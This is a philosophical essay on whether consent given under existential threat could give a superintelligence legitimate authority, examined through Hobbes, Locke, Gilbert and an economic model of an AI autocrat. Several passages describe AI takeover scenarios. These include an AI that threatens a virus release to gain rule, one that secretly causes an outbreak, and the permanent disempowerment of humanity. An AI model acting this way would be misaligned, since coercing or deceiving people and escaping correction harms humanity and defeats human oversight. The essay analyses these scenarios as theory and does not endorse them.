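# Consent under existential threat as a basis for rule by a superintelligence

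## What it would mean to accept a superintelligence's rule under threat

Philosophers have long asked whether people who submit to a ruler out of fear have agreed to be ruled. A superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, would be an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution at almost every intellectual task. If humanity accepted such a system's rule because the alternative looked like extinction or irreversible collapse, it is unclear whether that acceptance would give the system a right to rule.

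Suppose an engineered virus kills forty million people in one winter, and instructions for making a worse one are circulating online. A superintelligent system could stop the next release by monitoring every laboratory and every order for synthetic DNA, and by sending police in any country to the right place in time. To do this, it would need final authority over laboratories, borders, communications and the use of force everywhere, because the virus could escape from a single country outside the arrangement. Governments put the proposal to their voters after a five-week campaign. Most people dislike the idea but vote for it because they believe refusal would mean the end of civilization, and their parliaments ratify the result. From then on the system governs, and nobody has a practical way of removing it.

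### Power, authority and consent

The vote leaves the system with a great deal of power, which is the ability to make people comply. If an airline tries to fly during a lockdown, the system can disable the plane. Authority, by contrast, is a right to rule that gives others a duty to obey. If the system has authority, the airline does wrong by flying even if it has found a way around the controls.

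The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority, which a state has when it keeps order and people generally obey because they think it is entitled to command, from authority proper, which it has only if it really is entitled. The entry also describes a weaker status, in which a state is justified in giving orders and enforcing them although nobody has a duty to obey. An AI that seized the world's laboratories for a month to stop the virus might have this weaker status. The seizure might not be wrong, even if the scientists had no duty to obey. Accepting a duty to obey concedes much more, because most theorists think the duty depends on who gave the order and not on the order's merits, so subjects would have to obey some orders they thought were mistaken.

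Legitimacy has two common meanings. Social scientists often mean that people believe in a regime's right to rule, which a poll after the vote could measure. Many philosophers hold that a legitimate authority actually has that right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*. A poll can't settle whether it does, and a record of good decisions can't either, at least not without further argument. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows best may therefore give orders. For example, a doctor may know exactly what a patient should eat but have no right to command it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies Estlund's point to superintelligence.

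Consent is traditionally what turns power into authority. Valid consent is agreement that changes what the parties may do to each other or owe each other. Legal philosophers call this the "moral magic" of consent, a phrase that *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) takes up. For example, a surgeon's cut would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. Consent to a ruler has to go further, like an open-ended promise in which a person takes on a duty now and also gives the ruler the power to create more duties later.

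The voters in the story had good reasons for voting yes, but good reasons are not enough to give a superintelligence the right to rule. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to burn down his shop is choosing sensibly, and the gang still has no right to the money. The gang has coerced him, which means it got him to agree by threatening to make him worse off if he refused. Yet a terrible alternative does not always invalidate an agreement. A patient with a gangrenous leg has no acceptable alternative to amputation, and the surgeon who operates with his agreement does not wrong him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of combatants who promise to lay down their arms if the other side will spare them, a promise that most people think is binding. This case makes it hard to draw the line simply at threats, because the enemy who receives the promise is also the one who would do the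 killing.

The shopkeeper and the patient both choose the best available option, but only the patient's agreement changes what the other party is permitted to do. Whether a choice is rational depends on the options and what the chooser believes about them. Valid consent may also depend on how the options became so bad and whether the chooser had the right to make the choice.

That last condition is hard to meet in the story, because the majority decides for people who voted no, for children and for people not yet born. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) raises the same difficulty about a much smaller matter, the terms and conditions of digital services. A person's agreement is doubtful when it imposes burdens on others, since nobody has the authority to accept those burdens on their behalf.

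The arrangement is also hard to leave. People often delegate decisions and later take them back, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which humans lose both their influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of ever restoring it. A clause that let voters withdraw might not help much. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that ordinary political authorization is conditional, but would become unconditional under a superintelligence because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment.

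### Four cases

Nothing so far explains where the virus came from. The story has at least four versions, and philosophical positions on consent under threat disagree about them.

- Case A: the AI itself threatens. The system announces that it will release the second virus unless governments give it the last word.
- Case B: people who control the AI threaten. The directors of the company that runs the system, or the leaders of a state that has taken it over, make the same announcement. The system would govern in name, and they would govern the system.
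- Case C: the danger comes from a third party, from nature or from a race that no one controls. A cult made the virus, or it crossed over from bats, or rival states stumbled into it while each tried to stay ahead of the others. The AI and its makers had no part in this and are only offering help.
- Case D: those who offer the rule helped to cause the danger. They threaten nobody. But the company behind the system had sold the cult its design software, after its own staff had warned against the sale, and now it offers the only remedy.

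The voters' fear, the number of deaths they expect and their reasoning for voting yes can be the same in all four cases. If the validity of consent depended only on the voters' state of mind, their consent would be valid in all four cases or in none, but if it depends on how the danger arose, it could be valid in some and not in others. A system able to police the whole world could presumably also arrange an outbreak and conceal its part in it, so voters who believed they were in case C might be in case D and have no way to find out.

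### Why the question is live

Much of the case for taking such a vote seriously comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which hardly mentions AI rule. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

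He argues by elimination. He imagines a technology with which anybody could destroy a city, and supposes that one person in a million cannot be deterred from using it, which is more than eight thousand people today. Secrecy fails because others will rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere, and punishment fails against people who do not mind dying. That leaves policing good enough to intercept almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to bind states that would rather not take part.

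Bostrom's threshold for devastation is lower than extinction. It includes the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade, or anything at least as bad. He thinks even people who value their country's sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to something as terrible as a nuclear holocaust. He expects strong public support for extreme measures once a few great cities have been destroyed. He also warns that the time between seeing a danger and having to act on it could be as short as hours or days, much less than the five weeks the campaign takes in the story.

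All this concerns what would work and what frightened people might sensibly prefer, not what they would owe afterwards. Bostrom is open about the difference. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would be satisfactory if one dominant superpower imposed a solution on everybody else in a dire enough emergency. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the protection would be worth the risk of despotism. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

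A superintelligence could fill the role that the argument leaves open. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off every threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. But if it goes bad, so does all of civilization, with no neighboring state to intervene or take in refugees, and surveillance might make it stable forever. Bostrom thought that some kind of singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that a catastrophe could make support for one grow faster, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

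Humanity might also have little ability to refuse. The essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) starts from the premise that democracy depends on a balance of power in which no single actor can do too much damage. Suppose that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence and the head of the program decides to keep it. If the president sends the army to the data centers, the AI defeats the army. If Congress orders a handover, the agency can ignore the order. Democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it. This would be true even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted, and regardless of whether a democracy or a dictatorship built it first.

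Readers of the essay replied that several superintelligences might check one another, and that an agency like DARPA would probably hand its system to the government, much as Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over. Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful about liberal institutions in general. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that these institutions have steered societies past earlier predictions of crisis and remain the best approach even after AI has transformed the economy. If the essay is right, however, it becomes hard to tell asking from threatening, because an actor that everyone knows is unbeatable does not need to say what will happen if people refuse.

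People might also hand over control without anyone threatening them. Phillip John Middleton's essay *Pillars To Convergence* (2023) imagines an election debate in 2070 in which an artificial general intelligence outperforms its human rivals and wins the seat. Voters experience the change as relief from responsibility. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a handover driven by competition, in which firms replace human managers with AI because those that hold back lose to competitors, and armies come to rely on automated defenses that they cannot remove without endangering the country. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that humans could lose control in such small steps even if no AI ever tried to seize it. The competitive version belongs to case C, since each participant gives way to a pressure that no single party applies. Middleton's voters are harder to classify because they face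 no danger, but his story depends on the machine being extraordinarily persuasive, and skilled manipulation may damage consent as much as a threat does.

Forecasters disagree about how soon this could matter. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview from November, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of an AI takeover in that time nearer to 10 per cent than to 1. Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), from later that month, brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI progress will accelerate explosively and produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent, which is still high for an event of this size, and his median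 date for full automation is 2040.

Rost cites researchers who regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. If consent is that important, it matters a great deal whether agreement given out of fear would count as consent.

### Five views

Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that an agreement made out of fear is still binding. On this view, people who vote under threat to accept a superintelligence's rule are bound by their vote. Others hold that force makes an agreement void, as Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides for treaties that a state obtains by unlawful force. A third view is that whether the agreement binds depends on who made the threat, so an innocent rescuer may hold people to it, but whoever created the danger may not. Others hold that even an innocent rescuer may bind people only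 to a fair bargain. Some think that a superintelligence's right to rule, if it could have one, would come from what its rule did for the people under it, not from their consent.

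## Hobbes: an agreement made from fear still binds

Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, two years after the English Parliament had the king beheaded. The new republic told adult men to promise it their loyalty, and many royalists wondered whether a promise to the people who had defeated them in war could bind them. Hobbes thought it could. His argument is about what people do when they promise, not whether victors deserve to rule or rule well, and it would cover voters who submit to a superintelligence almost as easily as it covers defeated royalists.

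### The ransom and the thief

In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, "Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts", Hobbes imagines people living without government. Each may do whatever he judges will keep him alive, and since almost anything might help, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies. This right is only a liberty and puts no duty on anyone else, so two people can have a right to the same apple, and neither wrongs the other by grabbing it. Nobody can count on living long under these conditions, so Hobbes argues that it is rational for people to give up some of their liberty if others will do the same.

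For Hobbes, giving up a right means standing out of another person's way. When two people do this in exchange, they make a contract. If one of them is to deliver later and the other trusts him in the meantime, the contract is a covenant. Breaking a covenant is an injustice, which Hobbes likens to contradicting oneself, because the person chooses to undo what he chose to do.

Hobbes holds that fear does not void a covenant. A captive who promises an enemy a ransom owes the money, because he has received his life in return. A weaker prince who accepts a bad peace because he fears a stronger one must keep it. Even a man who promises money to a thief must pay, until the civil law releases him. Hobbes reasons that if a person may lawfully do something without being obliged to, he may also lawfully covenant to do it out of fear, and he may not lawfully break a lawful covenant. No law of nature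 forbids giving money to a thief, so a person can promise to do it and is then bound to pay.

The principle holds only if frightened people can choose, and in chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes argues that they can. A merchant who throws his goods into the sea because he fears the ship will sink does so "very willingly", and he could have refused. For Hobbes, a person is free when nothing outside him stops him from doing what he wants. A threat changes only what he wants, without physically restraining him. In all four cases, the voters who accepted the superintelligence's rule were as free as the merchant in this sense, because nobody physically stopped them from voting against it.

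The citizens of Brazil may still have lacked the right to make this promise. Hobbes holds that an earlier covenant makes a later one void, since a man who has given his right to one person today cannot give it to another tomorrow. The citizens already owe obedience to Brazil, so a referendum alone could not transfer that obedience. Ratification by their parliament could, if parliament is the sovereign, because a sovereign may consent to transfer its power.

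A court can release the thief's victim from the promise, an escape that the other frightened people lack. Hobbes thinks that every subject, including the thief, authorizes whatever the sovereign does, so when a court cancels the promise, the thief has in effect canceled it himself. The directors in case B, who threaten to release the virus, are also subjects of some state, and its courts could release anyone who had promised them something. But if their AI can defeat the army, the directors resemble the stronger prince rather than a thief in a commonwealth. An AI that makes the threat on its own account, as in case A, may never have been anyone's subject, and if so, no court could cancel a promise on its behalf.

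### Fear of one another and fear of the ruler

Chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, extends the argument from ransoms to governments. In a commonwealth by institution, people choose a sovereign because they are afraid of one another. In a commonwealth by acquisition, they submit to the person they are afraid of, who has their lives in his power. Hobbes says this is the only difference between the two. Both groups act from fear, so if fear made covenants void, no subject of any government would owe obedience.

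Hobbes needed both stories because he wanted to show that the violent one is as good as the peaceful one, as Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019), a set of course notes, explains. The ruler's rights come out the same. He cannot forfeit his power, his subjects cannot accuse him of wronging them, and he judges what peace requires. A monarch who governs one nation by its choice and another by conquest may not demand more of the conquered one. (J. Matthew Hoye dissents from this reading. In a reply to commentators, the European Hobbes Society's *On J. Matthew Hoye*, he argues that chapter 12 of *Leviathan* preserves a fundamental distinction between the two kinds of regime.)

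Cases A and B are acquisition. The conqueror is the AI in A and the directors in B. Case C is close to institution. Rival states that give an AI final authority because each fears the others are doing what Hobbes's founders do, except that their sovereign is a machine. A virus from bats fits this model less closely, but there too people are not submitting to the thing they fear. Case D, in which the company had sold its software to the cult, looks the same as C to the voters, and Hobbes has no rule that would treat it differently. He might say that the company broke its own country's laws but that the covenant still binds.

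This argument defeats only the claim that fear as such makes an agreement void. A critic can make the narrower claim that an agreement is void when the party who receives the promise made the threat in order to get it. On that view, neighbors who fear one another can still validly appoint a third person to keep the peace, so ordinary governments keep their title to rule and only the conqueror loses his. Locke and Rousseau both denied that force could give anyone such a title. To defend case A, Hobbes has to return to his examples of the ransom and the thief, where he considers only what the frightened person may lawfully do and not how the other party behaved. A critic who thinks that nobody can gain a right by threatening people will reject that principle, and the point about fear in ordinary governments gives him no reason to accept it. He might add that an AI built in a data center under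 national law resembles the thief, so a court should be able to cancel the promises it extorted.

Hobbes could answer that law is irrelevant once the system has become too powerful for anyone to enforce the law against it. He thinks independent states are always in a condition of war with one another, with their cannons pointed at their neighbors, and he would presumably say the same of a state and an AI it could not control.

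He could also point out that the weaker side needs its promises to bind. A captive whose word is worthless has nothing to offer, and the captor may as well kill him. Burlamaqui later argued similarly that surrenders have to bind if wars are to end. If humanity faced something it could not defeat, it might be glad to be able to make a promise that the other side could rely on. But people make threats because they expect to gain from them, and a humanity known to honor extorted covenants would be a more attractive target. This problem is greatest in cases A and B. It hardly arises in case C, where the threat is a bat virus, which does not respond to incentives.

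*Prisoner, Sailor, Soldier, Spy* (2024), by the political theorist Daniel Luban, is the most developed recent defense of Hobbes. Luban argues that Hobbes's doctrine withstands the most common philosophical objections and is politically better than the alternatives his critics left behind. He traces the doctrine to Aristotle, who thought that people can be praised or blamed only for voluntary actions, but did not treat voluntariness as the main test of whether an action is good. In an interview with Collin, Luban says that later liberals put much more moral weight on free individual choice, which is why the idea of a voluntary choice at gunpoint now disturbs people.

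Luban compares Hobbes to Robert Hale, a twentieth-century American legal scholar who saw coercion everywhere in economic life. If they are right, there is no clear line between free and forced bargains, and a society can only try to distribute coercion in the way that best serves the common good. This makes it hard to dismiss the vote in the story merely because people voted under pressure, since people also take jobs under pressure. But it also makes the vote less useful to the AI, because if almost every choice counts as voluntary, people's voluntary acceptance of a ruler is little evidence that the arrangement is a good one. One would have to look at how it distributes power. Hobbes did not draw that conclusion, and wanted consent that is so easily given to support an almost unlimited right to rule.

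### What the frightened party keeps

Hobbes does set limits, and several of them would matter more under a superintelligence than they did under a king.

Hobbes argues that nobody can give up the right to resist being killed. Every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, and letting himself be killed brings him none, so a person who seems to promise this cannot have meant it. Hobbes points out that governments send criminals to execution under armed guard, even though the criminals consented to the law that condemned them. The same right lets people disobey an order to go without food, air or medicine. Suppose the superintelligence seals an infected town and stops deliveries of drugs. The people inside do no wrong by trying to break out, and they may band together to defend one another because they are all in danger of death, but people in the next town may not help them.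 The superintelligence also does the townspeople no wrong by shooting them, because they authorized its actions when they submitted.

For Hobbes, a captive in chains owes his captor nothing. He works only to avoid cruelty and has made no covenant, so he may "justly" break his bonds and kill his captor. His obligation begins when the victor trusts him with the liberty of his body in return for a promise not to run away or do violence. The victor's right to rule therefore comes from the captive's covenant rather than from the victory, and the covenant requires the victor to unchain him.

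In *“Trust” in Hobbes’s Political Thought*, the political theorist Deborah Baumgold (2013) argues that trust of this sort is the key to the whole theory. She quotes an earlier version of the argument from Hobbes's *De Cive*, in which the trusted servant has enough liberty to flee, quit his service or contrive some "mischief" against his master. By that standard, a superintelligence that watches every laboratory and can stop any plane might not be trusting anyone. Its subjects could be well fed and free to travel and still count as captives, because they could neither threaten the system nor escape it.

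Who counts as a slave for Hobbes depends on how literally he meant the chains. Luban (2018), in *Hobbesian Slavery*, considers the worry that Hobbes defined slaves so narrowly that their right to resist is one hardly anyone could use. He concludes that Hobbes had a wider group in mind, although the strict logic of the theory might point the other way. If the wider reading is right, the AI's claim that anyone has a duty to obey it weakens as it gets better at preventing disobedience.

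A third limit is that fear arising later can void a covenant. Without a common power to enforce it, a covenant that both sides are to perform later becomes void on any reasonable suspicion that the other side will not perform, because whoever performs first only betrays himself to his enemy. This fits the vote quite well, since people would give up control of their laboratories and armies at once, while the AI would protect them for as long as it chose. But the suspicion has to come from a new fact, because whatever did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from performing.

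The covenant is then not equally firm in all four cases. In case A everyone knew when they voted that the AI was willing to kill them, so they cannot cite that willingness later as grounds for release. In case D the voters may learn afterwards that the company sold the cult its software. That is a new fact, but it releases them only if it shows that the company or its system is unlikely to keep the bargain. A memo showing that the AI is storing more viruses would presumably be enough. An open threat therefore creates a firmer covenant than a hidden one, which follows from the premises but is hard to accept as a moral verdict.

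For Hobbes, the duty to obey lasts only as long as the ruler's power to protect. "The end of obedience is protection," he writes in *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, and he thinks people will naturally turn to whoever can provide it. In *Of the Office of the Soveraign Representative*, he describes the sovereign as "trusted" with power for the safety of the people. Baumgold sees a kind of accountability here, because subjects may change their allegiance when a regime fails. That gave a seventeenth-century king some reason to protect his subjects, since there was usually a rival claimant nearby. If the superintelligence is the only power left in the world, people it stops protecting are released from their duty to obey but have nobody else to turn to.

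The voters could not easily write a better safeguard into the agreement. Hobbes says that a sovereign's grant of liberty is void if it would leave the sovereign unable to keep its subjects safe, unless the sovereign plainly gives up its power altogether. A charter that exempted private laboratories from inspection would probably be void under this rule, and the AI would decide whether it was.

Hobbes also finds consent among people who voted no or never voted. In the book's closing chapter, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he says that someone who has made no express promise but lives openly under a government's protection is understood to have submitted to it. Someone who lives there in secret may be treated as a spy. Even infants owe obedience to whoever keeps them alive, because everyone is supposed to promise obedience to a person with the power to save or destroy him. This accounts for children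 and dissenters, but if merely staying alive in the open counts as consent, a superintelligence that governed the whole planet would have everyone's consent almost immediately, whatever they thought of it. Baumgold reports Kinch Hoekstra's view that if such tacit and attributed consent does not count, Hobbes is really a theorist of de facto power.

Finally, a covenant needs acceptance on both sides. Hobbes says that people cannot covenant with animals, because animals do not understand speech and cannot accept or transfer rights. They cannot covenant with God either, except through revelation or through those who govern in his name, because otherwise they do not know whether he has accepted. A superintelligence would understand speech. It is harder to say whether it would accept anything, in the sense of giving up a liberty it used to have, and its subjects might be unable to tell real acceptance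 from a display of it. If it can't accept, case A contains no covenant, because a conqueror's title rests on the losers' covenant with him. Case B contains one, but with the directors. Case C could still contain one, because people institute a sovereign by covenanting with one another, which they can do whether or not the machine accepts anything.

### A ruler nobody can resist

Acceptance might not be needed if the ruler needs no covenant. In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes derives God's right to rule from "irresistible power", rather than from his having created people or from their gratitude. By nature everyone had a right to reign over everyone else, but nobody was strong enough to do it, so people laid the right aside for safety and set up a sovereign by consent. A man with irresistible power would have had no reason to lay the right aside and could have ruled everyone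 at his own discretion.

Hobbes applies this to "any man" and to "those" whose power is irresistible, not only to God. The argument also seems to cover a machine, if the point is simply that the stronger party never had a reason to give up its natural right. On this reading, the superintelligence in the story would have had the same right without the vote, and it would make no difference whether it had caused the virus, since power is the only ground of the right.

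The first of three difficulties is whether any AI would be irresistible in the required sense. Hobbes says people must be subject to God's power whether they want to be or not, and can never escape it. A superintelligence would depend on chips and electricity, and it might have rivals or flaws it did not know about. If it still needs people to vote, it may not yet be irresistible.

The second is that the right in question may be the kind described in chapter 14, a liberty that puts no duty on anyone. Luban stresses that Hobbes's natural rights impose no obligations on others, and that slaves may therefore resist masters who have done them no injustice. If the AI's right to rule is like this, neither the AI's rule nor human attempts to shut it down would be wrong, though the attempts would fail. The AI would lack authority in the sense that concerns the voters, because nobody would have a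 duty to obey it.

In chapter 31, Hobbes also separates God's subjects from his enemies. The subjects are those who believe that God governs the world and has given commands, with rewards and punishments attached. Everyone else is an enemy, although God has no less power over them. In chapter 21, Hobbes says that no one has any obligation that does not arise from some act of his own. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 31 unless people become subjects by some kind of acknowledgment. On that reading, a superintelligence could have unlimited power over the planet and the right to use it, and still have no subjects until people acknowledged its commands. Its authority over them would therefore depend on their consent.

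### What kind of obligation fear can create

Scholars have never agreed on what Hobbes means when he says that a covenant obliges. In *Liberty and contractual obligation*, Eggers describes the traditional view that the laws of nature are maxims of self-interest and the obligations are merely prudential. He also describes the challenge to this view from A. E. Taylor and Howard Warrender. Kiesselbach argues in *Hobbes’s Struggle with Contractual Obligation* that Hobbes was never satisfied with his attempts to prove that keeping contracts is always advisable.

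If "you are obliged to obey" means only "you would be foolish not to", then a covenant with an unbeatable superintelligence adds nothing to its power, because disobeying it would be foolish anyway. The covenant matters only if it gives people a reason to comply even when they could get away with disobedience.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers a reason of that kind without relying on Hobbes's psychology. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) opposes the view of most philosophers that coerced agreements do not bind and perhaps are not agreements at all. They often argue that a genuine agreement creates a moral obligation by definition and that coercion prevents any moral obligation, so a coerced agreement is impossible. Gilbert replies that people normally know when they have made an agreement. If the argument were sound, they would first have to decide whether the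 pressure on them amounted to coercion. That may be a delicate moral judgment, and nobody needs to make it in order to agree to something.

Gilbert also answers the objection that agreements must be voluntary. If a trickster hides a contract so that Betty thinks she is giving an autograph, Betty has not decided to sign a contract. But she may well decide to sign one if someone holds a gun to her head. That signature is involuntary in one sense, but Gilbert sees no reason why an agreement should need more than the decision. The voters in the story resemble Betty at gunpoint in cases A and B. Even in case D, where the sale has been concealed from them, they know what they are agreeing to.

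In Gilbert's account an agreement is a joint decision. For example, Mike and Jane might agree that he will walk the dog at three and she will feed it at five. Neither is committed until both are, and if either breaks the agreement, both are free of it. Gilbert compares a personal decision to a lock with one key, which the person who made the decision can use at any time, and a joint commitment to a lock that opens only when every party turns their own key. Each party therefore has a reason to act that they cannot cancel alone, which Gilbert calls an obligation.

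A coerced agreement still creates an obligation, but the coercer gains much less from it. If Ben agrees to marry Emily because her father is pointing a shotgun at him, he has an obligation to marry her, which may decide the matter if he is otherwise undecided. But the father may have no moral right to the marriage and no ground for complaint if Ben backs out. If Emily promises an intruder with a knife that she will sit still while he ransacks the house, she may have a moral duty to run as soon as he leaves the room. Gilbert says that such obligations last as long as the agreement stands, but other considerations can outweigh them.

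Gilbert applies this to Hobbes's conqueror in a footnote. Another philosopher had found it hardly plausible that a conqueror could become justified by making captives pledge allegiance to save their lives. Gilbert accepts that the pledge may lack certain moral implications, but insists that it still affects what the captives have reason to do. She adds that the conqueror may well have noticed this.

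This gives a superintelligence about half of what Hobbes promised. After the vote in case A, people would have some reason to comply, and they could not cancel the agreement by voting again, because the AI would also have to agree. But the AI would have no moral claim to their obedience, and they should break the agreement if keeping it meant some great evil. The AI would also have little reason to rely on them. Chwang, who accepts Gilbert's argument that coerced promises are possible, points out that a mugger who makes his victim promise to mail him the money has less reason to expect it than a charity that simply asked.

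### Whether the ruler would keep its side

In Hobbes's covenant, people obey in exchange for life and liberty, so it matters whether a superintelligence would keep providing them once it no longer had to. The economist Henry Thompson models this question in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025). He assumes an AI that wants resources, such as zinc, and gives no weight to human welfare. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and Thompson asks what might stop it from taking everything.

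If a government can punish the AI for theft, and people would lose less by punishing it than by being robbed, the AI trades instead of stealing. If the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, people can move some of their production to a rival's territory, so the AI limits how much it takes in order to keep them. The voters gave up both protections when they accepted a single final authority everywhere, because nobody can then punish the AI and there is no rival territory to move to.

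Thompson's third setting is the one that fits them. A single AI rules people who cannot leave, and it chooses between taking everything and taking a share each period, which he calls taxation. If it takes everything, people no longer have much incentive to produce, and it gets little from then on. Let *S* be what it gains by seizing everything now, *s* the smaller amount it can take in each later period, and *T* what it collects in each period if it taxes. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be its patience, meaning how much a gain in the next period is worth to it now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax when

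δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI taxes if δ is at least 0.67, that is, if it values a gain in the next period at two-thirds or more of the same gain now. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He calls such an AI a rational autocrat. It might even limit its own powers, for instance by fixing a tax schedule, if that led people to produce more. An AI that owned people as slaves would have a similar reason to feed, educate and heal them.

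Such a ruler would have a motive to stop the next virus, since it would lose the taxes of anyone who died. That is fairly close to what Hobbes wanted from a sovereign. But the motive depends on people's output, while Hobbes's covenant promises life to each person. In the model, the AI has no reason to protect someone who costs more to keep than he produces. Under Hobbes's rule about protection, that person would owe the AI no obedience, but he would still be unprotected.

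The result depends heavily on human work staying valuable. Thompson expects this because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, its processing power might be worth more in designing nanomachines, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to people. This shows that the AI could gain from trade with people who already exist and have what they need to work, but not that it would gain more by leaving them their farmland and electricity than by building machines to use the same land and power.

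By this inequality, the protection weakens quickly as *T* falls. If machines can do most of the work, so that *T* falls from 40 to 15 while the other numbers stay the same, the AI needs a δ of at least 0.94. As *T* approaches *s*, the required δ approaches 1, a value the model doesn't allow. An AI that wanted the land and energy people use, but not what they make, would take everything however patient it was.

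The AI might also be less patient. If it expected a rival or successor to replace it soon, it would have less reason to preserve its tax base. Thompson considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many systems have insecure claims to the same zinc. People can then produce just enough to live on, leaving little worth stealing, and the AI may pay in advance for future output if it is patient enough. The AI would then be performing first and trusting people to keep their word. But this strategy requires that people be able to refuse to work, and an AI willing to threaten them with a virus could also use that threat to make them work.

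Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is shortsighted. The vote would bring about the first two conditions. He separately considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to steal from them, he says, but might harm them as a side effect, as a factory pollutes a river. People might then be able to pay it to stop, but he doesn't explain what they could offer a system that needs nothing from them.

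## Locke, Rousseau and Hume: force gives no right to rule

Hobbes asked whether a frightened person can make a promise. A generation later, John Locke considered what the person using force gains by it, and argued in the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that wrongful force gives no right to the promises it extorts. Jean-Jacques Rousseau agreed that force creates no right, and also denied that people could sell themselves to a conqueror. David Hume thought that hardly any government had ever rested on free consent.

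### The robber and the deeds

Locke imagines a robber who breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him seal deeds that hand over his estate. The deeds would not make the robber its owner. Locke argues that a conqueror who unjustly forces people into submission has no better claim to rule them, because the injury is the same whether a king or a petty villain commits it. A higher rank or more followers can only make the crime worse.

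If a promise is extorted "by force, without right", Locke says, it does not bind the person who made it, so a conqueror gains no right to rule from a people's forced agreement to submit. Defending his rule by pointing to that agreement concedes that he needs their consent and that conquest alone gave him no right. Locke says forced promises "bind not at all" and compares them to a horse taken by force. The taker must return the horse at once, and the owner may take it back. In the same way, the extorter must release his victim from the promise, and if he doesn't, the victim may release himself. The victim's having spoken the words doesn't change this, just as handing over a purse at gunpoint gives the thief no right to it.

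Locke can therefore accept much of what Hobbes said about fear and choice. Some writers had long held that extorted consent is still consent. Grotius, in *On Promises*, saw some reason in their view and cited Aristotle's example of goods thrown overboard in a storm, which Hobbes also used. The man who hands over his purse has also made a choice. Locke denies only that the thief can gain a right from it. He argues that obligations come from the law of nature, and that this law cannot oblige anyone through a violation of its own rules.

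Locke is less clear about whether the promise has any force before the victim rejects it. He says the victim may choose whether to perform it, which sounds like a voidable agreement, one that stands until the wronged party cancels it. If the vote in case A were voidable, the AI would have authority until people canceled it. But Locke concludes that the conquered have no obligation to a government imposed in this way, which fits better with the vote being void, meaning it never had any force.

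Locke says that a man who is robbed can seek redress in court, or his son can do so later if he is unable to. The conquered have no court on earth, so Locke allows them to "appeal to heaven", meaning armed resistance, and their descendants may repeat the appeal until they recover a legislature that the majority approves. He thinks the Greek Christians of his day may throw off Turkish rule whenever they get the chance, even long after the conquest. But he warns that anyone who makes this appeal must be sure that he is in the right and that the right is worth fighting for. He also says that a victim with no means of redress can only be patient. People under a superintelligence that nobody could remove might keep the right to resist for centuries without ever being able to use it.

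### What a just conqueror gains

Locke makes an exception for a conqueror who fights a just war. People who use unjust force forfeit their right to life, so the victor has absolute power over those who took part in the war against him. But he gains no power over anyone else. His allies remain at least as free as before. Civilians who took no part keep their liberty, because they never authorized their rulers to wage an unjust war. The children of the guilty are also free, since a father cannot forfeit his child's liberty.

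Locke argues that even the guilty lose their property only as far as the victor needs it to repair his losses. He doubts that those losses could ever equal the value of a country. An invader usually destroys one or two years' harvests, and even five years' harvests are worth much less than permanent ownership of the land. If there is not enough to both compensate the victor and keep the children of the guilty from starving, the victor must give up part of his claim.

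Suppose the AI in case C tracks down and defeats the cult that made the virus. By Locke's rules, the AI would have absolute power over the cultists who took part and could make them work to pay for the damage. It would gain no power over the citizens of Brazil, who either helped it or stayed out of the fight. They might owe it thanks, but it could gain a right to rule them only through their consent.

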